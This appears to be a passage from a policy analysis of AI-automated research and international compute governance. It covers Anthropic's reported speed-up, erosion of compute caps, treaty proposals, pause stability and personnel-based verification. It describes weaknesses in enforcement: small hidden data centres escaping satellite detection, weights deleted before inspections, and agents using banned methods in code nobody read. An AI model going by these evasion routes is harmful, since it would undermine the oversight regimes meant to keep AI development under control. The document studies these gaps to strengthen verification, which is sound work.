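Whether to subtract the contribution of extra compute from Anthropic's speed-up depends on the question. Someone asking what caused the speed-up could fairly credit AI with all of it, since better agents were the reason the company bought more research compute. Under a freeze on chips, though, the company couldn't have bought that compute, and only the gain from labour would remain.

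Suppose that before October 2025, growing training compute and better software each contributed one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles to four units and training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra does a similar calculation and gets 2.5 to 3 times.

Now suppose that labour and research compute matter equally, so that the pace of software progress is the square root of their product. If research compute followed its old trend, labour must have become nine times as productive. If research compute instead rose to three times its old trend, a threefold gain in labour is enough. METR's doubling fits both cases equally well, but they have very different consequences for a country that stops adding chips:

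| | Research compute followed its old trend | Research compute rose to 3 times its trend |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research labour needed for a doubled total | 9 times | 3 times |
| Pace of software progress without the extra research compute | 3 times the old pace | 1.7 times the old pace |
| Total progress if training compute also stops growing | 1.5 times the old total | 0.9 times the old total |

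These are the paces at the start of a freeze, and they would change later depending on the returns to research effort. A chip freeze would leave Anthropic progressing faster than it did before agents became useful in the left-hand column, and slightly slower in the right-hand column.

Ball's point about inference makes even the left-hand column harder to interpret, because the labour runs on chips too. Labour could be nine times as productive because each agent is better, or because the company runs many more agents on many more chips. If compute were frozen, the gains from better agents would remain, but running more agents would take chips away from experiments and customers.

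Tadepalli inferred the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. METR had figures on training compute and on spending for agents' inference, but the published version lacks the breakdown a reader would need to choose a column. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also looked at Anthropic's inputs and found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the company's acceleration. Their analysis does not determine how much came from AI.

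METR reports no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or ideas will stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The finding is about a company that expects to keep buying chips, so it gives little guidance about a company that can't buy more.

### What a clean fixed-compute test would need

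A test of software-only progress would start with a single budget of chip time for the agents' inference, model-generated training data, experiments, and the runs that produce a new model. If the budget left out the agents' inference, gains from extra chips would look like gains from better research.

At least two groups would then work on the same problem with equally skilled people and equal budgets. One would use the newest agents, and the other would use agents from before the speed-up, or none. Each group would decide how to divide its chips between agents and experiments, as a country under a cap would have to. Both would have the same access to outside papers and data, so that what they learned from other developers would not affect the difference in their results.

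A rising test score is a poor way to compare the two groups, because scores also rise with extra training compute. The organisers could instead measure how much compute each group's best method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. They would need new tests that neither group had seen, including some open-ended tasks graded by people, since METR's figure may not apply to tasks that a computer can't check.

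Such a trial would also have to last long enough for each group to train better agents with its own methods and use them in the next round, because a single round would measure only how much today's agents help. It would need more than one pair of groups, since a lucky discovery in one group could outweigh the effect of the agents.

The randomised trials that Cunningham and colleagues proposed would measure much of this if the agents' inference came out of the same compute budget as the experiments. Anthropic's test of how much models can speed up a piece of training code already holds the chips constant, but it covers only one small, easily checked step of the research cycle. A full trial would be expensive, and a company racing its competitors has little reason to give half its researchers old tools for a year.

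### Productivity, code and the automation index

The largest figures are employees' own estimates. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model in October estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, the estimate was about half that. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and making individuals faster doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

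Cotra calculates that AI must be multiplying researchers' labour by about 10, and she finds it striking that staff report a similar figure. Her calculation starts from METR's doubling and assumes that compute kept growing at its old rate, so the match is informative only if that assumption holds. If research compute also grew faster, a smaller gain in labour would have produced the same result, and the figures staff gave in polls would be too high.

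In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had already doubted the fourfold gain that Anthropic reported in April. Taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would do just as well if it lost all its AI assistance but every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

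Surveys outside the company give smaller numbers. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Their median estimate of the gain in speed was higher, at 3 times, perhaps because people use the time they save on tasks that matter less. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR noted reasons to suspect that all these answers are too high. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

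Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company also merged 8 times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, used standard economic models to estimate what that eightfold rise implies for research as a whole. All the models gave a gain of more than 2 times from coding agents alone. He assumed that code is as good and as concise, line for line, as it was before 2025. If agents write longer programs for the same job, the line count would be inflated. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

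In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges research work would affect the whole series. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with near full automation by the end of that year. That is a long extrapolation from a few months of data. The index also doesn't measure how much compute the projects used.

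### How agents do on real research tasks

OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours.

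The same announcement included monthly data from January to July on how often OpenAI's agents succeed at real tasks of different lengths. In September Ramez Naam, a technology writer, read the data as showing no clear improvement. OpenAI published a longer series in November with a revised method, and Google DeepMind has released a similar chart for a single period. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses these to calculate the length of task at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. This is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. If the usual link between index scores and METR's task-length measurements held inside these companies, agents should manage tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI, or about nine hours, and 41 times as long at Google, or about six hours. From June to October OpenAI's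 figure grew much more slowly than that link predicts.

Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist working on familiar code might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because a computer has to be able to score them. METR has also had trouble with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

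Naam's figures contradict METR's less directly than they seem to. A researcher who gives agents dozens of short jobs a day, checks the results and throws away the failures can work much faster even if no agent can be trusted alone for an hour. That fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI as an assistant. People probably also give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The figures are still evidence against forecasts in which agents soon run long projects on their own. Naam says he could use hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI.

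*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, reports an independent test of agents on whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. Repeating the test on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

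Two papers are a very small sample, and people who have already answered a question their own way may judge a different answer harshly. Both companies have also trained stronger models since. But the result matches OpenAI's breakdown of its coding agents' output, where planning makes up a minimal share. Poor judgement matters a good deal when the number of chips is fixed, because the agent uses up experiment compute on bad ideas.

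Almost every number here comes from a company's own announcement or from an outsider whom a company invited in. The RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) concluded that no one, including the leading AI companies and the main hardware vendors, systematically reports how much of AI research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI produced. The compute figure would help a lot in showing which column of the table above describes Anthropic.

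## What happens to compute caps when software keeps improving

Any limit that counts chips or operations gets weaker as software improves, even if everyone obeys it. Since outsiders don't know how fast software is improving inside AI companies, they can't say how long such a limit would stay effective. The answer also depends on what the limit counts, and proposals use three different kinds of cap.

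### Three kinds of cap

A per-run cap limits the compute used in any one training run. Under the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. Inspectors from the United States and China then check the plan on site, and both must approve it in writing. The treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, though its technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology.

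A per-run cap doesn't restrict the use of research agents, the code and training data they produce, or the number of experiments developers run below the cap. The draft requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP, which is ten times the compute of a typical small test.

Scher and colleagues add a rule, missing from most per-run caps, that runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list. A developer could therefore test a new method only below 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list.

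A cumulative cap limits the total compute an actor may use over a period or put into a line of models. Barnett's example is 10^21 FLOP a month, renewed each month or after an audit. That is a very small budget, since a single H100 would use it up by running all month at about 40 per cent of its top speed. A central body could track use by allocating time on shared computers, or chips could carry counters that stop them when the budget runs out. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that on-chip controls good enough to use against capable states would take two to five years to develop.

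What a cumulative cap restricts depends on which operations it counts. If it counts every operation, agents, experiments and training all share one budget. If it counts only training, developers can run as many agents as they have chips for. Even a training-only cumulative cap closes a gap in the per-run cap, under which ten permitted runs on the same model can add up to ten times the limit. Scher and colleagues partly address this gap by setting a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model, but that limit also applies to each run separately.

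An installed-stock cap limits the number or combined speed of the chips an actor may hold or run. Barnett's example is 5,000 trillion operations a second, which is five H100s or 16 of the older A100 chips. Governments would register chips and check where each one is. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), governments could require the main chip makers to hand over production and sales records, then compare these with the compute that known projects declare. The cap allows any kind of research, as long as all of it fits on the permitted chips.

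The MIRI draft would require countries to register every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and update the register every 90 days, but it would not cap the total stock of chips. Countries could keep any number in monitored facilities, and factories could go on making more as long as inspectors could track them.

### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a per-run cap of C stays the same while software becomes g times as efficient each year. After t years, the largest permitted run achieves as much as a run of this size would have achieved with the original methods:

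effective compute = C × g^t

If software efficiency triples each year, a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP can achieve after one year what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap was set. DeepSeek used about that much to train DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues consider close to the state of the art in August 2025. The equivalent rises to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP after three years and 8.1 × 10^25 after four.

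Under a fixed compute budget, if software improves by a factor of g each year, effective compute grows by a factor of M in ln M / ln g years. A hundredfold gain takes about 4.2 years if software improves threefold a year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold. Threefold is the historical estimate for pre-training, and sixtyfold is the highest catch-up estimate.

A developer under a cap would probably progress at the faster catch-up rate until it matched the frontier models of 2025, and at the slower frontier rate after that. Barnett notes that 10^24 FLOP is 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train those models. Closing that gap would take 10 to 20 months at 16-fold a year, the median catch-up estimate, or two to four years at threefold a year.

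An agreement that capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP would begin with research agents that took far more than that to train, and these would remain the best available until the permitted runs produced better ones. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have openly released weights, so the draft agreement limits only further training and doesn't try to stop people using them. The existing agents could immediately start work on making the permitted runs more efficient.

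The formula also assumes that g, the yearly factor, stays constant. If agents doubled it each year, from 3 to 6 to 12, the gain after three years would be 3 × 6 × 12 = 216, compared with 27 at a steady threefold. If a shortage of experiment compute slowed research, the gain would be smaller than 27.

Software can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress. They worry more about such jumps than about steady gains, because governments would have time to notice steady gains weakening the agreement. An approach to AI other than deep learning might need so little compute that the caps would hardly affect it.

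### Lowering the cap every year

If software improvements multiply effective compute by g each year, a treaty with an initial cap of C would have to lower the cap to C / g^t after t years to keep effective compute constant. At a threefold yearly gain, the threshold for banned runs would fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. Over the same period, the threshold above which runs need approval would fall from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed can perform in 28 hours.

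The size of the largest unmonitored group of chips would have to fall too, or the same number of chips could do more each year as software improved. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. After a hundredfold software gain, they could do in a year what would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the original methods, which is within the range of frontier training runs in 2025.

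| Yearly software gain | Time until a fixed cap allows 100 times the effective compute | Time until a falling 16-H100 line reaches one H100 | Time for any falling line to drop tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 8 months | 7 months |

Scher and colleagues expect that if software gains continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor them and consider it morally undesirable to try.

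Enforcement would become difficult well before that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could find hidden data centres of different sizes. At around 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. A smaller one looks more like an ordinary commercial building, and at 100 H100-equivalents the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. In the one open study the paper relies on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than open researchers. But a satellite search could well miss a facility of 1,000 H100s, which can perform about 10^25 FLOP in a year, ten times the MIRI draft's limit for one run.

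Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape notice if its owner tried to hide it. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

They found that the other two parts of enforcement, monitoring declared facilities and tracking new chips, hold up much better as the threshold falls. Inspectors monitor each chip in a declared facility, so they can apply a lower limit there, although at greater cost. Governments can also still track new chips from the factory, and if they track every one, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. A falling cap could therefore remain enforceable for a long time inside declared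 facilities, while chips missed in that search would become more useful every year.

Hidden chips wear out, and MIRI's plan for countries outside the agreement relies on this, because export controls would make it hard for them to replace their chips. But a country would have to lose two-thirds of its chips every year to cancel out a threefold yearly gain in software. MIRI acknowledges that, in the extreme case, research in a country outside the agreement could eliminate the coalition's advantage in compute, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

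### How the caps work together

At a third of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 10^26 FLOP a year. That is enough for about 100 training runs at a per-run cap of 10^24 FLOP, each using all the chips for about three and a half days. A per-run cap alone therefore does little to limit how much research the owner of 10,000 chips can do.

Suppose the agreement adds a cumulative cap of 10^25 FLOP a year. If the cap covers only training, the developer can do ten full-size runs and use the other nine-tenths of its capacity for agents. If it covers every operation, the developer has to leave its chips idle for nine-tenths of the year.

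Over a whole year, the limit on yearly operations allows the same amount of work as a cap of 1,000 chips, but it lets a developer with more chips do that work faster. With 10,000 chips, the developer could use the year's allowance in just over five weeks, while with 1,000 it would need the full year. A government that fears a rival suddenly rushing to build a more powerful model would therefore get more warning from a limit on chips than from a limit on yearly operations.

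A stock cap is also the only one of the three that limits agents, experiments and training together without anyone having to classify each operation. Inspectors only have to know where the chips are, so they don't need to tell an experiment from a training run, or training data made by a model from an answer to a customer.

A cap on the number of chips doesn't stop software progress on those chips. The erosion formula applies to a stock of chips as well as to a training run. After a hundredfold gain in software efficiency, 10,000 chips could run a hundred times as many copies of an agent of the same ability.

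Under both a stock cap and a per-run cap, a developer with 10,000 chips can run only about 100 tests a year at the largest permitted size, however good the software becomes. The limit would hardly affect a developer whose ideas worked equally well in small tests.

### The numbers in actual proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and the methods to verify them, and found that four set numerical limits. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025. The table lists speed limits in both H100s and operations per second.

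| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring for speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Not set | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 a second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 a second (100 H100s) |
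| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 a second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 a second (1,000 H100s) |

The loosest ban allows 1,000 times as much compute as the strictest. If software efficiency triples every year, developers under a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need 6.3 years to train what a cap of 10^27 FLOP allows on the first day.

The speed limits can matter more than the limits on training. If a speed limit covers all the chips that work on one run, a developer running at a third of top speed could perform only about 10^26 FLOP a year under the proposal by Miotti and colleagues. It would need more than nine years to reach the ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP. Under Aguirre's proposal, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under a year.

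Other proposals would let an international body develop models that companies may not. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Bilge in which a joint laboratory would develop any model above 10^23 FLOP, with a higher threshold at 2.5 × 10^25. It also describes one by Cass-Beggs and others that sets limits by level of risk instead of FLOP. Better software doesn't loosen a risk-based limit, but someone has to judge the risk before the training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it.

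The rules for changing a threshold matter as much as its starting value. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil proposed no restrictions below a "danger threshold", regulation above it, and a ban above a "moratorium threshold" initially set at 10^24 FLOP. An international institution would update the moratorium threshold, partly because new algorithms make models more powerful for the same compute. The ban in Miotti's 2025 proposal starts at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher, even though two years of software progress would call for a lower number. The two bans may target different levels of capability, but the increase shows that a threshold can move a long way for reasons other than efficiency.

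Scher and colleagues let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. Thirty days is quick enough to keep up with steady software progress, since a fixed cap in effect loosens by about 9 per cent a month if software efficiency triples each year and by about 40 per cent if it improves sixtyfold. But if either government objects, the old, higher cap returns. A treaty could instead schedule yearly reductions that continue unless both governments agree to stop them.

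The technical body has to know how fast software is improving. Scher and colleagues propose that it test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and track how capable they are for their size. If those models used only approved methods, though, the tests would reveal little about better methods that someone was keeping secret. An unapproved method in a declared run would be evidence of illegal research, but a developer hiding such a method would have no reason to declare a run that used it.

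### What caps still achieve

The strongest argument for caps is that without them, compute keeps growing while software improves. If the largest training runs grew 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has done, and software improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year. With a fixed per-run cap, it would grow only threefold a year. After three years, effective compute would have grown almost 1,000-fold without the cap and 27-fold with it.

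A cap may also slow the software progress that weakens it, because researchers need compute to find better methods. Barnett counts this as a separate benefit from blocking large runs directly, since it may lengthen the time before anyone can build a dangerous system with less compute than the cap allows. If a cap reduced the yearly software gain from 3x to about 1.7x, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, a hundredfold gain would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2.

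A cap would also slow or block the later work of confirming a technique in large models, which Barnett's figures mostly leave out. Compute per technique grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing speed that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. Researchers were therefore choosing to spend more on each discovery, which may mean that the remaining discoveries require the extra spending.

It may also only mean that they could afford it. Barnett thinks a cap could push researchers towards methods that help smaller systems more, and those gains erode a cap fastest. Governments would therefore probably have to combine caps with other measures, such as laws.

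A stock cap, unlike a per-run cap, also limits how many agents can work at once. If each researcher's agents used 8 to 17 H100s, roughly the figure for OpenAI's median researcher in August 2026, 10,000 chips could support about 600 to 1,250 researchers and their agents, with no chips left for experiments. That limit would rise as agents needed less compute.

### How long a pause could last

A pause is stricter than a cap because countries stop improving their most capable models altogether. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses an economic model to study how long two rival countries would keep to a pause. Gan assumes that both keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheated later would have more chips to cheat with, and its rival would have less time to respond.

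In the main example, one country is six months behind the other. If the leader stopped and the follower didn't, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. If both sides paused for 12 months, the follower could then catch up by cheating for 8.6 months. After a 24-month pause, it would need 5.7 months.

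Gan then gives each outcome a value for each country. An open race is worth 1.0 and a joint pause 2.5. If one country cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitoring exposes the cheating in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the race. A country that cheats therefore risks getting 1.0 instead of 2.5 for a chance at 3.2.

Monitoring has to make that gamble unattractive. At the start of the pause, a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheat within 12 months is enough. As the time to catch up shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to have the same chance, which makes monitoring cost more. Neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the pause, which is 1.5. In the example, the cost of deterring cheating reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the necessary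 monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either country.

Changing the assumptions moves that date a long way:

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
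| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less risky and so more valuable to both sides. The 31.8-month figure comes from the pause's planned length of 36 months. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up, so the model no longer applies.

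These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win. In the main example, the leader would still be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, even if it stayed paused for the full 36 months. If only reaching that goal first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

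Whether the pause is supportable also depends on the risk of catastrophe, which the AI Futures scenario puts at 75 per cent for unrestrained development. When Gan uses the scenario's risks instead of the milder ones in the example, the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond isn't believable.

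Gan's deadline exists because the number of chips keeps growing, so a cap on the stock of chips would remove it. In the model, if research capacity stopped growing, the follower's catch-up time would stay above 12 months for as long as the pause lasted. But better software would have much the same effect as more chips. In the main example, compute doubles every six months, which means it quadruples each year. If a fixed stock of chips became four times as efficient at research each year, the time to respond would shrink just as fast. Gan doesn't consider this case because the model assumes that both countries really do stop their research on more capable AI, which counting their chips couldn't confirm.

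## Why monitoring human researchers works less well when AI does the research

Counting chips can't show whether a country has stopped trying to improve its AI, so proposals for a halt also rely on watching the people who could do the research. Past secret projects needed many people. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen*. The FBI checked all of their backgrounds, but Soviet spies still got in.

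In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues call this approach personnel-based verification. It relies on the difficulty of keeping a secret in a large group, since any member may report the project, give it away in an interview or attract the attention of a foreign intelligence service. The approach needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, whereas methods for checking what chips are doing still need a lot of development.

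### How many people inspectors would have to watch

The number depends on how much skill someone needs before inspectors take an interest. Scher and colleagues collected rough figures for the MIRI draft:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust with the compute for a frontier model | Under 150 |
| Technical staff of the leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
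| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 comes from the contributor lists that companies publish with their models. Six recent lists from American and Chinese companies total 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues nearly doubled that number to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher put the technical staff of the top companies at only 1,000 to 2,000. Companies also define "contributor" differently. Baker and colleagues counted 287 for GPT-4, 85 of them "core", and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, 712 of them core. The lists probably leave out many people who could report a violation, such as those who build and maintain data centres.

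A government could know where each of 5,000 people works, but it couldn't do that for everyone who has taken a machine learning course. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would notice a large secret effort. They are less confident that it would notice a few researchers developing a different kind of AI on ordinary hardware.

A ban would itself reduce the number of people doing the research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

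### What each tool relies on

Article IX of the MIRI draft would have each country set up an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to the banned ones, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. Other countries could check compliance by interviewing these researchers, monitoring their employment and stationing auditors in high-risk organisations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home country may oversee them. The treaty published online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a nearly identical Article IX, except that an international agency does the interviewing and countries also monitor the researchers' whereabouts.

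Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two monitor researchers' employment, and Scher is the first author of both. Five of the eight protect whistleblowers, and four use interviews or other human sources.

An interview is useful if the researcher knows something and struggles to hide it. People can agree on a false story in advance, but their accounts may differ in the details. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors may question the operators of nuclear sites. Scher also proposes that governments fund research into lie detection. The CIA and the NSA require all their staff to take polygraph tests, though scientists have not established that these tests work for screening. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would make interviews stronger,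 but don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

A whistleblower also has to be willing to speak. Reporting a secret state project is more dangerous than reporting a fraud, because the informant's own government is the offender. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban retaliation, cancel any contract that forbids disclosure, and offer asylum to informants and their families. There is some precedent for the asylum, since a 1992 US law created up to 750 visas for weapons scientists and other experts from the former Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues are more cautious about payments, which a government might see as bribing its citizens to defect. For comparison, the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

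*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that more than 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and that about 80 per cent of those insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The sample includes only people who came forward, so it doesn't show how many others knew and kept quiet. If the pattern holds for AI, many reports would come from mid-level staff, and projects need fewer such staff as agents take over their work.

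A cheaper method would be to have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that their organisation is not doing restricted research and has no plans to. Similarly, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of US companies to certify their accounts every quarter, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher expects such statements to be ineffective against a highly competent adversary, which could choose signatories who know nothing about the research or are willing to lie.

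The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Each plant has two, who walk around, talk to staff and read the daily logs. Auditors at an AI company could do much the same, but only in organisations that governments already know about. They would also learn a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that access that reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for that rival to exploit in a later crisis, and that the problem is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building. AI companies are a clear example, since the same staff and chips can both serve customers and run banned experiments.

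Monitoring employment relies on experts being scarce enough that their absence is noticeable. If 50 leading researchers left their jobs within a few months and none turned up elsewhere, an intelligence service would want to know where they had gone. Governments can also help the researchers they monitor. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work so that their skills would not spread. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of an agreement.

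When one of these tools produces a lead, inspectors need a way to follow it up. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse. No country has ever used this right. The MIRI draft contains a weaker version, in which the host must open the site within 24 hours but the Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus. The United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The 24-hour window is also a bigger problem for monitoring research than for monitoring chips, because operators could delete a model and all its experiment records in minutes but couldn't empty a large data centre unnoticed in a day.

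In the talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. He described the list of methods as a "kitchen sink approach" and wasn't sure it would work even against human researchers.

### What changes when agents do the research

These tools depend on research needing a fair number of knowledgeable people. Hundreds work on a leading model today, and many write code, run experiments and read results. As agents take over that work, fewer people have to know about a project. For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect automation to make personnel-based verification less effective. They also warn that a violator may involve only a small group that it has vetted carefully and keeps under surveillance, which is much easier with ten people than with 300.

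The scarce skill is also stored in a file instead of in people's heads. An expert takes years to train, works in one place at a time and leaves an employment record. Anyone who has the weights of a capable research agent can delete every running copy before an inspection. The owner may not notice if a thief copies the file, because the original stays in place. Scher considers AI systems much harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller models that run on consumer hardware.

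Staff may also not understand what their agents have found. A researcher who devised a training method can describe it to an inspector, but a manager who told agents to make training cheaper may know only that it got cheaper. In Anthropic's project on supervising stronger models, agents designed every experiment. The manager of such a project could truthfully sign a statement that they knew of no banned research, even if the agents had used a banned method in code that nobody read.

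*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as they automate the process. A law requiring this would make interviews and signed statements more informative at companies that obeyed it, but it would not help with a hidden project.

Finally, automation lets groups without experts do AI research. Scher worries about three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or poorly funded researchers acting on their own. He expects the last group to make slow progress, if any, without automation, but capable agents could help them do much more. The same agents could help a ministry or company that had never employed an AI researcher, and inspectors would have no reason to put its staff on a list of people to monitor.

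Scher concludes that most AI research needs both human experts and compute until models become good enough at it, and only compute after that. A project would also need the model itself, which he discusses separately. Judging by what its staff told METR, Anthropic still needed human experts for most AI research as of October 2026.

### One covert project, before and after automation

Suppose a country signs an agreement and hides 1,000 H100s. Inspectors keep a list of the 1,000 people in that country who could advance the frontier, and interview 100 of them at random each year. Suppose also that anyone who knows the project's purpose has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. All these numbers are invented.

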